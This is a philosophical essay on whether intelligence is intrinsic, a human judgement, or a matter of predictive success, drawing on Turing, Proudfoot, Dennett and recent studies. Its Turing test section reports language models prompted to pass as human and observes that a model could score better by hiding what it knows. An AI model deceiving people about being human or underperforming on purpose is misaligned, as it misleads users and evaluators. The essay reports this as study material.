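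Segundo-Ortin and Calvo reply that plants are much more flexible than garage doors. In one experiment they describe, Dener and colleagues split the roots of pea plants between two pots, one with a constant level of nutrients and one with a varying level. When the constant pot held enough nutrients to live on, the plants grew more roots there. When it didn't, they grew more in the varying pot, which looks like a sensible gamble. The plant *Lavatera cretica* turns its leaves during the night to face the coming sunrise, and keeps doing so for several days without sunlight.

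Adams agrees that anticipation can be a sign of cognition, but only if the mechanism behind it represents the future. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo object that Adams has confused the ability that needs explaining with one theory of how it works. The objection is fair if the question is whether plants anticipate, but Adams is asking about the mechanism, and leaf movements alone can't refute him. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo concede that plants might combine cues by simple rules, with high salt overriding the pull of gravity.

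Sims accepts that cognitive states must be about something but rejects Adams's requirement that they involve concepts. Adams says he is describing what cognitive scientists mean by "cognition". But cognitive scientists also study how baseball players catch fly balls, and a player can do this without concepts, by moving so that the ball stays steady in view. Adams could reply that this isn't research on cognition, but he would be arguing in a circle unless he had a reason other than his own criterion.

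Sims requires anticipation, rather than concepts, and the anticipation must serve an organism's long-term stability. For example, the gut bacterium *E. coli* cuts back its oxygen-based respiration before the oxygen runs out. A moon slows down as it approaches the far point of its orbit, but it anticipates nothing because it hasn't learned anything and has no condition to maintain. Sims also excludes a robot cell that learns to avoid water that is too hot or too cold. The cell could keep its temperature steady while running out of energy, so a steady temperature is not a goal for the whole system.

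A state's meaning therefore depends on the organism. Being surrounded by air, for example, is good for a person but bad for a fish. This does not make meaning observer-relative, because the fish will suffocate in air no matter who is watching. But meaning's dependence on the organism does imply that Sims, like Jaeger, relies on self-maintenance.

Chis-Ciure and Levin try to show that living tissue meets Adams's conditions in a basic form. In flatworms, they report, an electrical pattern indicates how many heads to regrow after an injury, which may differ from the number the worm has now. The pattern is an arbitrary sign that the cells have to interpret, and they sometimes misinterpret signals and grow the wrong thing. This is a reasonable case for aboutness and error but a weak one for aspects, because calling a sign arbitrary only means that it could have meant something else. Adams wants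 a system that can represent one thing in two ways, as people can with temperature and molecular energy, and Chis-Ciure and Levin don't give an example of cells doing that.

### Sharing an ancestor

Biologists often decide whether two animals have the same trait by looking at their ancestry. As *Cognitive ontology in terms of cognitive homology* explains, a bat's wing, a human arm and a whale's flipper all evolved from the forearm of a common ancestor. A dragonfly's wing is used for flight like a bat's, but it did not evolve from that forearm, so it does not count as the same trait.

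In *What Could Cognition Be, If Not Human Cognition?*, the philosopher Figdor (2022) argues that scientists should classify cognitive abilities within the same evolutionary framework. She criticizes researchers on cognition in simple organisms for their "freewheeling use of functional ascriptions". If a slime mold and a person both change their behavior after an experience, it doesn't follow that both have the same trait, memory. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* similarly criticizes comparative psychologists for assuming that distant branches of life evolved the same general abilities.

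Chis-Ciure and Levin answer that to attribute cognition to a system is to make a claim about which tools work on it. They accept that such claims are observer-relative, but say that researchers must justify them by making new discoveries. This doesn't address Figdor's question. Two abilities with separate origins might respond to the same kind of training, and they would then be different traits, as she says, even though Chis-Ciure and Levin would be right to use the same methods on both. In *What Are We Talking About When We Talk About Cognition?* (2024), Figdor herself describes human, cybernetic and evolutionary ways of thinking about cognition. She says that each supports a valid research program, and leaves open how they will eventually relate to each other.

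Ancestry also can't determine what counts as intelligence. A creature from another planet could be intelligent even though it would share no ancestors with anything on Earth. Figdor's framework is better suited to the narrower question of whether two species on Earth have the same ability.

### Having categories of one's own

Observers simplify what they see. A biologist who says that a bacterium is moving toward food ignores most of what its molecules are doing. Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, argue that the bacterium simplifies too. Its signaling chemistry responds to some differences between molecules and ignores others, so in effect it sorts them into categories. Horibe and Suzuki call this *internal coarse-graining*. The categories then limit what the molecules do next, without breaking any laws of physics.

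The bacterium's own chemistry groups its states, whereas only the observer's table grouped the first and fourth states of the rock that "ran" a traffic light together as red. In Horibe and Suzuki's notation, the system compresses its microscopic states X into its own variables V^S, and the observer compresses the same X into V^O. The system's actual dynamics are F_S, and the observer's model of them is F_O.

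For Horibe and Suzuki, a system is an agent if its categories shape its later behavior in this way and it generated these constraints itself. A rolling stone has no categories. A Watt governor, whose spinning arms close a steam valve as an engine speeds up, limits what the valve does but compresses no information. Language models do both, but engineers chose the objective that shaped them. Bacteria meet both conditions, so they count as agents.

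Horibe and Suzuki suggest changing a system's surroundings to find out whether it generates its own constraints. If it reorganizes to keep itself going, in ways that no fixed model F_O captures, the constraints are its own. For example, *E. coli* responds to warming as if oxygen were about to run out. When experimenters reversed the usual relation between temperature and oxygen, the population evolved over many generations to weaken this association. Any one bacterium may have kept the old association all its life, so the experiment is better evidence about the lineage than about the cell.

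The two researchers acknowledge that the available measures of coarse-graining are external evaluations, and they locate agency at the interface between system and observer. Their framework separates the system's contribution from the observer's without claiming to remove the observer, which is a weaker position than denying premise 1.

### Intrinsic and still trivial

Denying premise 1 does not guarantee that "intelligent" excludes anything. If every physical object had a mind regardless of who observed it, having a mind would be intrinsic, but saying that something has a mind would still be trivial.

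A milder version of this problem appears in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025). The paper uses "realist" for someone who thinks intelligence is a single capacity on which systems can be ranked, and "pluralist" for someone who thinks there are many separate capacities, each tied to a particular body and environment. Desert ants, for example, find their way home by tracking how far they have gone and in which direction. A realist might say that ants and human hikers solve the same problem, path planning, by different methods. A pluralist replies that "path planning" is an analyst's category, and that the ant and the hiker face different problems.

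Pluralists can still hold that each capacity is a fact about the animal and its environment. But if every strategy that keeps a species alive counts as intelligent, then nearly every living thing is intelligent. Oldenburg and colleagues concede that the word then "loses discriminatory power" and suggest asking instead how efficient, innovative or dangerous to others a system is.

Realists avoid the "anything goes" objection but need a common scale. Legg and Hutter's proposal adds up an agent's performance across many environments, weighting each environment. If one agent does better underwater and another on land, their ranking can depend on the weights. A realist has to show that one set of weights is correct, or else two people can rank the same agents in opposite orders without either being mistaken.

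### Boundaries, timescales and levels

The proposals disagree about some of the simplest cases:

| What a system needs | Examples that qualify | Examples that do not |
|---|---|---|
| To make and maintain itself | bacteria, people | hurricanes, language models |
| To have states with concepts | people | bacteria, plants, garage doors |
| To anticipate what its stability will require | bacteria, slime molds | a moon, a robot cell |
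| To generate its own constraints | bacteria, people | stones, Watt governors, language models |

Applying any of them involves choices, but so does measuring mass. Someone weighing a car must decide whether to count the fuel. This does not make mass observer-relative, because the car with fuel and the car without it are two objects, each with its own mass. A choice is more damaging to the view that intelligence is a property of the system itself if it changes the result for the same object and nothing about the object favors one option over the other.

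Most boundary choices are like choosing whether to include the fuel when weighing a car. Oldenburg and colleagues ask what the unit of analysis should be in an octopus, whose arms do much of its neural processing. On Jaeger's account it is the whole animal, because an arm can't maintain itself without the rest. The boundary is less clear for a beaver, whose dam helps keep it alive, so perhaps the two together are organizationally closed. Keijzer, who also bases cognition on self-maintenance, includes external events that help maintain an organism's metabolism. Still, the beaver and the beaver with its dam can both qualify, just as a car has a mass with or without its fuel.

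Timescale is a harder problem for the criterion. A bacterial spore can lie dormant for years with almost no metabolism. It makes nothing in a given week, though it belongs to a life cycle in which the bacterium makes itself. Two biologists could agree on these facts and still disagree about whether the spore maintains itself. Their disagreement would be about what the definition means, and Jaeger could settle it by saying whether closure may lapse for a time. The criterion is hard to apply here, but that doesn't make it observer-relative.

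Questions about ancestry can be incomplete in a similar way. Bats and birds inherited their forelimbs from a common ancestor, but their wings evolved separately. Whether they share a trait inherited from that ancestor depends on whether the question is about forelimbs or wings. Once someone specifies which, their evolutionary history determines the answer.

Adams has a harder problem with error. Suppose an empty cardboard box blows under the garage door and the door stops. This can be described as the sensor misidentifying the box as a person or correctly detecting a large object. The sensor's physical state is the same either way, so something else has to determine what the state represents. For the door, that is presumably its owner's purposes, which makes the error observer-relative. For a living thing, Sims can appeal to what the organism needs to survive. Adams needs a similar basis,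 or his third condition depends on an observer's view of what a state is supposed to represent.

The choice of level matters most for simulated life. A simulated cell makes its own parts when described as software, but when described as hardware it is a computer that makes none of its parts. Both descriptions are accurate, and Jaeger counts only physical self-production. He can define his criterion that way, and whether a system meets it is then an objective matter. Astronomers made a similar choice in 2006 when they adopted a definition of "planet" that requires a body to have cleared its orbit, which excluded Pluto because, as a matter of fact, it has not.

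Jaeger's definition still needs a defense as a definition of *intelligence*. Chemists had good reason to define gold by its atomic number, because that number explains gold's color, density and resistance to rust. Self-maintenance does not unify the abilities on Jaeger's list in this way. Bacteria maintain themselves but do not reason, and Jaeger accepts that algorithms can handle reasoning, problem solving and some kinds of learning without maintaining themselves. Unless some other property explains why these abilities belong together, the main reason to call them all intelligence is that people already do.

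## The view that intelligence is a human judgement

Some philosophers think intelligent things share only the way people respond to them. "Intelligent" would then work like "beautiful", or like "red" on one common account of color. On that account, tomatoes and sunsets both count as red because they look red to people with normal sight in normal light, even though the physical causes differ.

In a section called "Intelligence as an emotional concept" of his 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, Turing wrote that how intelligent we judge something to be depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on its properties. He added that we have little temptation to imagine intelligence once we can explain and predict the thing's behavior. He then described an experiment in which a judge plays chess against a person and against a "paper machine", which is somebody following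 a written program with pencil and paper. The judge may find it hard to tell which is which.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing extended the game to conversation. A man and a woman, both out of sight, answer an interrogator's questions, and the man pretends to be the woman. Then a computer takes the man's part and pretends to be human. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. He also predicted that by about 2000, interrogators would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this figure was a forecast, not the pass mark.

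### Fixing the judges and the conditions

In *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot (2022) argues that by "emotional concept" Turing meant what philosophers now call a *response-dependent* concept, one that applies to a thing partly because of how certain people respond to it. On her reading, a computer is intelligent if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an unrestricted imitation game. Many readers instead take Turing to be saying that a machine thinks if it behaves as thinkers do. She thinks this doesn't explain the game, because if only the machine's behavior mattered, Turing could have given it a list of tasks, with no hidden human rival and no count of the interrogator's mistakes.

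"Unrestricted" means that the conversation can cover almost any topic, whereas the 1948 game covered only chess. An "average" interrogator is not an expert on machines. "In the actual world" excludes a machine that looks up every reply in a table too large to exist. Because Proudfoot writes "if" rather than "only if", an intelligent machine might still fail.

Proudfoot's criterion contradicts premise 3, that no observer is better placed than another. Somebody who admires the cleverness of a hurricane isn't judging it in the imitation game, so the admiration doesn't make the hurricane intelligent, just as looking red under a darkroom lamp doesn't make a white shirt red. Majority opinion doesn't determine what is intelligent either, since Turing called it absurd to use a Gallup poll to answer whether machines can think.

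The game also controls for some biases. Turing hid the contestants because he didn't want to penalize a machine for its "inability to shine in beauty competitions". Proudfoot adds that the human rival guards against the opposite bias, because an interrogator who sees minds everywhere will see one in both contestants and still have to choose between them.

Specifying judges helps only if we can find them without already knowing which things are intelligent. In *Deceptive Appearances*, Wheeler (2020) borrows the philosopher Crispin Wright's term "whatever-it-takes" for definitions that break this rule. An example is defining suitable judges as the people who recognize intelligence correctly. Proudfoot's criterion follows the rule, because anyone can find an interrogator who is not an expert on machines.

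It is less clear why such interrogators' judgement should be final. Turing excluded experts because people who understand a machine tend to stop calling it intelligent. Wheeler objects that, on Proudfoot's account, an expert who denies that a machine is intelligent is wrong simply because she disagrees with somebody who knows less. He prefers to treat "intelligent" like "water". People first picked out water by how it looks and feels, and later discovered that it is H2O, so they can now reject a liquid that only seems like water. Interrogators would similarly pick out likely cases of intelligence, and an underlying pattern of computation would determine which ones were real. This explains how both experts and novices can be mistaken, but it makes intelligence ultimately depend on a property of the system. Wheeler therefore comes close to denying premise 1, and he needs the likely cases to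 share a pattern that nobody has yet identified.

Another drawback of Proudfoot's "if" is that her criterion can show that something is intelligent but never that it isn't. A hurricane can't qualify by playing the game, but it might still qualify in some other way. The criterion therefore answers only half of the critics' complaint that "intelligent" excludes nothing. It removes the hurricane admirer's evidence without showing that the admirer is wrong. Changing "if" to "only if" would exclude hurricanes, but it would also exclude octopuses, babies and anyone else who can't converse by typing.

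### Surprise and social standing

In their Aeon essay on intelligence as a human label, the archaeologists Desmond and Haslam start from human evolution and don't specify a panel of judges. Our ancestors did better if they noticed who had found a good way of dealing with leopards, so people evolved to pay attention when somebody solves a problem in an unexpected way. Desmond and Haslam think we experience intelligence as this kind of surprise.

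Other species can set off the same reaction. California ground squirrels chew shed rattlesnake skin and rub it on their bodies, which disguises their scent, and people find this clever. People aren't impressed when the same squirrel freezes in front of a car, though freezing also protects squirrels from their natural predators. Surprise also wears off. Once computers could beat grandmasters at chess, many people stopped thinking of chess as a sign of real intelligence.

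This is a plausible account of how people use the word, but it barely limits how they use it. People's expectations differ, so two people can disagree about the squirrel without either being wrong. Desmond and Haslam also call some of these reactions "false positives". A reaction can only be a false positive by some standard, and that standard can't be surprise, because the squirrel really was surprising. They suggest studying how other species solve their own problems without holding them to human standards. That may be good advice, but critics wanted to know what the word excludes, and this comes close to giving up the word for other species.

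In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) argue that agency depends on social interaction instead of on one person's surprise. In their account, people attribute agency to one another, and it isn't a quantity inside an individual. Some of their evidence comes from grammar. English treats the boy the same way in "the boy threw the rock" and "the boy fell", while languages such as Samoan can mark the two differently, which gives anthropologists clues about whom speakers regard as an agent. Timaite and Castelle also ask when people start treating a machine as accountable for its actions. Sociologists call this treatment the *social licensing* of agency.

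A social license is a stronger constraint than surprise because one person can't create it on a whim. But Timaite and Castelle also worry that companies will persuade the public that AI products are agents, so that the products take the blame when something goes wrong. If agency is whatever a society grants, a successful campaign would turn the products into agents. Timaite and Castelle could still call the public's decision unwise or unfair, but it is hard to see how they could say the public was mistaken about the machines.

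### What happened when people played the game

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the game with 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then judged which one was human. A system's win rate is how often interrogators chose it over the person, so guessing would produce 50%.

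Two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (since retired) and Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, each played in two versions. One version had short instructions to convince the interrogator that it was human, along with background information such as recent news. The other also had a persona, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check whether interrogators could tell a machine from a human. If they failed with even ELIZA, we could learn little about a newer system from a 50% win rate.

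| System | Win rate, undergraduates | Win rate, online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The judges did well against ELIZA, but they couldn't reliably identify the human when the other witness was a model with a persona. They chose GPT-4.5 with the persona significantly more often than the human. In a follow-up with GPT-5 and 15-minute games, models still passed. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a similar result from 36 games in Finland, where the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times.

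Turing's benchmark was how often a man could pass for a woman, and Jones and Bergen didn't run that game. But GPT-4.5 with the persona would fall short only if men passed for women more than 73% of the time, which seems unlikely. So it was probably intelligent by Proudfoot's criterion.

The other rows make this hard to accept. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 lost most of its games and did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. Telling a model to use slang doesn't make it better at reasoning. Proudfoot could reply that an intelligent system can fail the test, but the test also ranks systems strangely. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, though it can do many things that ELIZA can't. In an earlier study, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), ELIZA won 22% of its games and the best version of GPT-3.5 won 20%.

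These results also bear on a dispute between Proudfoot and Bernardo Gonçalves, who argued that on her reading Turing should have built a machine simply to deceive. Proudfoot answered that there was no reason to expect such a machine, such as a chatbot with canned replies, to do better than others. ELIZA's results suggest she was right about canned replies. But the GPT-4.5 results partly support Gonçalves, because the model lost most of its games without instructions on how to seem human and won most of them with those instructions.

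The interrogators mostly weren't testing for intelligence. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12%. They most often based their verdicts on the witness's style of language or how the conversation flowed, according to their own explanations. Some chose a witness as the human because it had made an error, and verdicts based on a witness's lack of knowledge tended to be among the most accurate. A model could therefore do better by hiding what it knew. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". That is a problem for Proudfoot's criterion, which counts being mistaken for the human as appearing intelligent, because an interrogator might think both witnesses are intelligent and choose the one who makes typos.

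The win rates depend on both the systems and the judges. The undergraduates chose ELIZA 18% of the time and GPT-4.5 with the persona 69% of the time, which must be largely because the systems differ. Llama with the persona won 45% of its games among undergraduates and 65% among online workers, a gap that must come largely from the people taking part. The judges may not be the only cause of that gap, because the participants were also the human witnesses, and students can convince each other that they are human by talking about their campus. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) avoids this difficulty by showing the same pairs of written answers to human judges and to language models acting as judges, so the answers can't explain any difference in their verdicts.

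### Explaining a robot's behavior

In the imitation game, one witness really is human, so the interrogator can be wrong. In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* (2019), Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues asked a question whose answers could not be marked right or wrong. They showed 106 Italian speakers 34 short stories, each told in three photographs of a humanoid robot called iCub. Below each story was a slider between a mechanical explanation (such as a calibration problem) and a mental one (such as curiosity), and participants moved it toward whichever seemed more plausible. Overall they leaned toward the mechanical explanations, but they also gave a substantial number of mental ones.

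The wording of the explanations also depended on human judgement. Before the study, 14 people with philosophy degrees rated draft sentences from 0 for totally mechanistic to 10 for totally mentalistic, without knowing that the sentences described a robot. The sentences meant to be mechanistic averaged 4.3, close to the middle of the scale, and the researchers rewrote 15 pairs.

The answers to this questionnaire depend on the participants and the pictures. The participants never met the robot, and the researchers had digitally edited the photographs in ten of the stories, so a change to iCub's software would not have changed any answers. Marchesi and colleagues themselves say that people can explain a robot's behavior in mental terms without the robot having real intentions. The results are useful for predicting how people will talk about robots, but using the average slider position to judge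 iCub would mean relying on the kind of opinion poll that Turing rejected.

### When a whole population is wrong

Specifying an average judge rules out eccentric judgements, but it doesn't help if the average judge is wrong. In *The Embodied Hijack*, Macrine (2026) argues that most people may be wrong about chatbots. Throughout human evolution, fluent and responsive conversation came only from living bodies, so people learned to treat it as a sign of an agent. Macrine proposes that they respond to language models in the same way, even when they accept that the models have no inner life. If so, teaching people about AI won't do much to correct their judgements. The Turing test results partly fit this, since neither knowledge of language models nor experience with chatbots consistently made interrogators more accurate. But telling a person from a machine is a different task from deciding whether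 the machine has a mind.

Populations can also be wrong when they deny that others are intelligent. Noema's *Rethinking Intelligence In A More-Than-Human World* describes how elite white men were once the standard for human intelligence, and how humans then became the standard for animals. Suppose nearly everyone in a society thinks women are less intelligent than men. Their belief would be true if being intelligent just meant striking normal judges as intelligent.

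Defenders can reply that the judges are normal but are judging under bad conditions. A shopper who isn't sure about the color of a coat takes it to the window. A society can likewise improve the conditions by hiding whatever sets off its prejudices, as typed conversation does by concealing a person's face and voice. Macrine also recommends changing the conditions, by redesigning chatbots so that people's impressions of them are accurate.

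This reply is reasonable, but it needs a way to tell which conditions are better. Turing hid the contestants because he believed that looks have nothing to do with thinking. A poll of prejudiced judges might not have supported him. Macrine likewise relies on a view of what chatbots are that she didn't get by asking their users. To correct a whole population, then, defenders need some check on its judgements besides more judgements of the same kind. Dennett's check is whether treating a system as having beliefs and desires helps anyone predict what it will do.

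## The view that predictive success decides

On this view, people may describe a system however they like, but they can't choose how well the description predicts what the system does. In 1979, McCarthy made a related distinction. He called ascribing a belief to a machine *legitimate* if it expresses the same information about the machine that it would express about a person, and *useful* if it helps somebody understand, predict, repair or improve the machine.

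Ascribing beliefs to McCarthy's thermostat is legitimate but hardly useful. He admitted that nobody needs beliefs to study thermostats, and he defended the ascription partly to provoke people who thought such talk was sloppy. The one small benefit he found was that the same three beliefs and one goal describe all thermostats, however they measure temperature, so a person can predict what a particular model will do without having looked inside it.

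Ascribing beliefs to a machine is more useful when people know less about its structure. McCarthy gives the example of a time-sharing system, a program that divides one computer among many users. If it won't run somebody's program, a repairer might guess that it believes this user has just had a turn or has used up their quota. The repairer can often test these guesses while knowing little about how the system works inside.

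### The lectern

Dennett (1981) went further in *True Believers* and made prediction the only test of whether a system has beliefs. He holds that a system really is a believer if treating it as acting rationally on beliefs and desires, which he calls the intentional stance, yields many reliable predictions of its behavior.

He immediately asked whether this definition excludes anything. The lectern in his lecture room could be described as a rational agent that believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to remain there. Such an agent would stay put, and the lectern does. But everyone already knew the lectern would stay put, and the observer chose its beliefs and desires to match that behavior.

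The lectern example suggests constraining attributions by their *predictive gain*, which is how much better an attribution predicts than the best description of the same system that takes less work to state and apply. "It stays where it is" takes less work than a story about the center of civilization and predicts just as well, so attributing beliefs to the lectern has no predictive gain.

Lightning is a less clear case. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground but can be tricked into taking a second-best path, so the way to protect a water pump is to make a better path more obvious. The advice was sound, but "lightning tends to follow the path that conducts best" leads to the same precaution and is no harder to apply.

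By contrast, assuming that a chess computer wants to win helps to predict its moves. A player typically has many legal moves, but Dennett estimates that perhaps half a dozen are worth considering. If thirty moves are legal, somebody who knows only the rules has a one in thirty chance of guessing the computer's next move. Somebody who assumes that the computer wants to win has about a one in six chance, and it is hard to think of a simpler description that does as well.

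The ordinary thermostat fails this test for anyone who knows when it switches the heat on and off. The four planner-reward pairings for the stuck thermostat fail too, since "it always sets 20" predicts just as much as they do. The test doesn't show which of the four is right, but it gives us a reason to do without all of them.

Dennett is more lenient, because he sees only differences of degree between thermostats and people. He imagines improving a thermostat step by step. It gets an eye that can spot shivering people, and enough knowledge of geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if told that it is in Winnipeg in December. It also gets the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Someone could predict which dealer this device will choose by assuming that it wants to heat the house cheaply, but not by thinking of it as a switch.

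### Measuring a pattern in bits

An attribution can be worth making even if its predictions are sometimes wrong. To show how much error a pattern can survive, Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, printed six pictures, each with ten rows of ninety dots. A program drew every row by alternating ten black dots with ten white ones, which produces five black squares, but it also got some dots wrong at random. The share of wrong dots, or noise, ranged from 1% to 50%. The squares are obvious at 1% and invisible at 50%.

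Suppose someone wants to send one of these pictures to a friend. The crudest method, which Dennett calls the *bit map*, is to give the color of every dot in turn, which takes 900 bits. The sender can also describe the squares and then list the dots that don't fit. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone can come up with it. He takes this idea from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who called a series random if nothing much shorter than the series itself can specify it.

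Naming the wrong dots one at a time is wasteful. Each name takes about 10 bits, so at 10% noise the 90 wrong dots would use up all 900 bits. More efficient codes exist, and a formula from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, gives the average length of the best one. For n dots, of which a share p are wrong, it is:

n × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)]

With 900 dots, this gives:

| Noise | Wrong dots, on average | Bits needed to list them | Bits saved |
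|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 90 | 422 | 478 |
| 25% | 225 | 730 | 170 |
| 33% | 297 | 823 | 77 |
| 50% | 450 | 900 | 0 |

The sender also has to describe the squares, which might take a few dozen bits. These bits hardly matter at 1% noise, but they use up much of the saving at 33% and make the whole description slightly longer than the bit map at 50%. The same program printed all six pictures, but Dennett is reluctant to say that the last one contains a pattern nobody can discern. He thinks a pattern has to be something an observer could recognize, at least in principle.

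We can compare a goal to the squares, and actions that don't serve the goal to the wrong dots. If we say that a marble wants to reach the rim of its bowl but is hopeless at it, we have to count almost every movement as an exception. But when nearly everything is an exception, the exceptions again take few bits to list. At 99% noise, the picture is almost a perfect negative of the squares, and the list of exceptions to the negative takes only 73 bits. So counting bits, like comparing the lengths of programs, can't distinguish a goal from its opposite. For the marble we need neither goal, because "it rolls to the lowest point" is a shorter description.

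### How two bettors can both win

Compression is closely related to prediction. In *Patterns and Noise*, Powell credits Shannon with observing that an effective compressor is also an effective gambler. If a gambler bets at even odds on the color of each dot in the picture with 25% noise, always staking half their current money on the color that the regular squares predict, they can expect to double their money about 170 times over 900 dots, once for each bit that the squares save. At 50% noise they would have no reason to bet.

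Dennett imagines two bettors, Jones and Brown, who see different patterns in the same data. Jones sees the squares and accepts that a third of the dots won't fit. Brown has found a complicated regularity in what Jones calls noise, and is wrong only 5% of the time. If each stakes a dollar per dot at even odds, Jones makes $34 per hundred bets and Brown makes $90. But Brown's predictions take longer to calculate. If Jones can place three bets in the time Brown needs for one, Jones makes $102 while Brown makes $90. Jones's pattern is then more profitable, though less accurate, and both patterns are real.

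A third bettor might see horizontal stripes, with all-black rows alternating with all-white ones. Anyone is free to bet on stripes, but they would only break even, because the stripes agree with the squares on exactly 450 of the 900 dots. Dennett similarly notes that nobody has ever got rich by betting on astrology's patterns, "but only by selling the patterns to others".

Jones and Brown can also disagree about something much more important. In another of Dennett's examples, they agree about most of the beliefs and desires of a woman called Ella, and both predict her behavior well. Then Brown predicts that she will kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. If Brown is right, Jones can attribute the error to noise, just as Brown did after wrongly predicting whether Ella would order steak or lobster. Dennett concludes that there may be no deeper fact about which of them has described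 her real beliefs. We could give more weight to the errors that matter more, but we would have to choose the weights.

Interpretations of Ella can still be plainly wrong. Someone who claims she thought the bullets were foil-wrapped chocolates will need one far-fetched excuse after another. Dennett therefore accepts premise 3, that no observer is better placed than another, when he compares two equally successful interpreters, but not when he compares either of them with an astrologer.

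McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, argues against Dennett that if any pattern in a data set is real, then all of them are. Any data set is the sum of any pattern one chooses and a remainder, so there are infinitely many ways to divide it into pattern and noise. Scientists often find several useful patterns in one set of measurements. For example, sea level is about 20 kilometers higher at the equator than at the poles, which oceanographers attribute to the Earth's rotation. It is also some 150 meters higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka because of uneven gravity, and about 0.2 meters higher at the Pacific end of the Panama Canal than at the Atlantic end because of factors such as tides and currents. McAllister thinks no available criterion separates patterns like these from patterns that correspond to nothing in the world.

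Even if he is right, some of these patterns predict nothing. We could toss a coin 900 times, call the result a pattern, and record how it differs from one of Dennett's pictures. Together the tosses and the differences reproduce the picture exactly. But recording both takes about 1,800 bits, twice as many as the bit map, and the tosses don't help anyone predict the next dot. An attribution of intelligence that is equally useless for prediction is trivial, whether or not we call the pattern real.

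### An observer who knows all the physics

The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that someone with unlimited powers of calculation would seem to have no need to attribute beliefs or goals to anyone. His example was Martians who predict human society particle by particle. If only the predictions they make possible can justify such attributions, the Martians have no reason to make any. People would then be believers only to observers whose powers of calculation are limited, as ours are.

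Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing a real pattern. They could predict the exact finger movements of a stockbroker who phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors, but they wouldn't see that countless other movements, even by other people, would have had the same effect on the market.

He also imagines a prediction contest between an Earthling and a Martian. The Earthling hears Mrs. Gardner on the telephone with someone who is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner. She asks that person to pick up a bottle of wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will arrive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating a vast number of physical interactions, including one in which the car slows down at an intersection and avoids a crash. The Earthling's success without these calculations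 looks like magic to the Martian.

The contest shows that the Martian lacks a method that takes little calculation, but a being that can calculate anything without effort doesn't need one. It could even work out what would have happened if the broker's fingers had moved differently. Beliefs would give such a being no predictive gain, so predictive gain depends on how much effort calculation takes the observer. The definition in *Real Patterns* avoids this dependence because it requires only that a shorter description exist, whether or not anybody needs it.

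Dennett wrote that the decision to adopt the intentional stance is free, but that the facts about its success or failure are "perfectly objective". He wanted to avoid the conclusion that a person could be a believer from one observer's point of view but not from a cleverer observer's. jbkjr draws a more relativist conclusion from the same essay, arguing that a system stops looking like an agent to anyone who can predict it better from its mechanism, though that person may still treat it as an agent to save time.

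An observer inside the world may not be able to do what the Martians do, even with perfect knowledge of physics. McCarthy illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. Each cell has eight neighbors. If exactly two of them are on, the cell stays as it is at the next tick. If exactly three are on, the cell is on at the next tick, and otherwise it is off. This rule is the only physics in the Game of Life, but mathematicians have shown that patterns of cells can work as computers.

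McCarthy imagines robots made of these cells that know the rule and how their whole world began. They can simulate its history, but only more slowly than it happens, so they never catch up with the present. No shortcut could work for every pattern of cells, because someone could build a robot that used the shortcut to predict its own future and then did something else. McCarthy thought, though he had no proof, that a robot competing with others would need to ascribe beliefs and goals to them.

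Dennett uses the same game to show how much work the intentional stance can save. He imagines a huge pattern of cells that plays chess against itself. Predicting it from the rule would mean following a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks. Someone who realizes the pattern is playing chess can just look for white's best move and will usually be right, though the prediction can fail if the program plays badly or stray cells break the pattern.

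### The choice of language

The length of a description depends on the language. We could name one of Dennett's pictures "F" and send it as a single letter. Dennett answers that a system of names has to cover every picture we might send. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ possible pictures, so some names would have to be as long as the bit map. In any one language, fewer than one picture in 500 can have a description at least ten bits shorter than its bit map.

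This deals with proper names but not with every difference between languages. The picture with 33% noise has a real pattern in a language with a short word for rows of alternating squares, but not in a language that needs 80 bits to describe the squares, because that description saves only 77 bits. The picture with 1% noise clearly has a real pattern in both languages.

A translator program can convert descriptions from one programming language into another, so the shortest descriptions in the two languages can't differ in length by more than the length of the translator. That difference hardly matters for a long record of behavior, but the translator could be longer than a picture of only 900 dots. The choice of language therefore matters most when data are scarce or a pattern is weak. It also affects intelligence scores that weight tasks by the length of their shortest descriptions.

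A critic could still look at a system's behavior first and then invent a language in which a favorite attribution is short. The philosopher Tyler Millhouse offers a way to resist this. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Really Real Patterns*, he argues that a pattern is less likely to be real if it takes a more complex interpretation to see it. One example is the brain activity that researchers seemed to find when they scanned a dead salmon. The rock that "ran" a traffic light does badly by this standard because its table needs a new entry for every minute.

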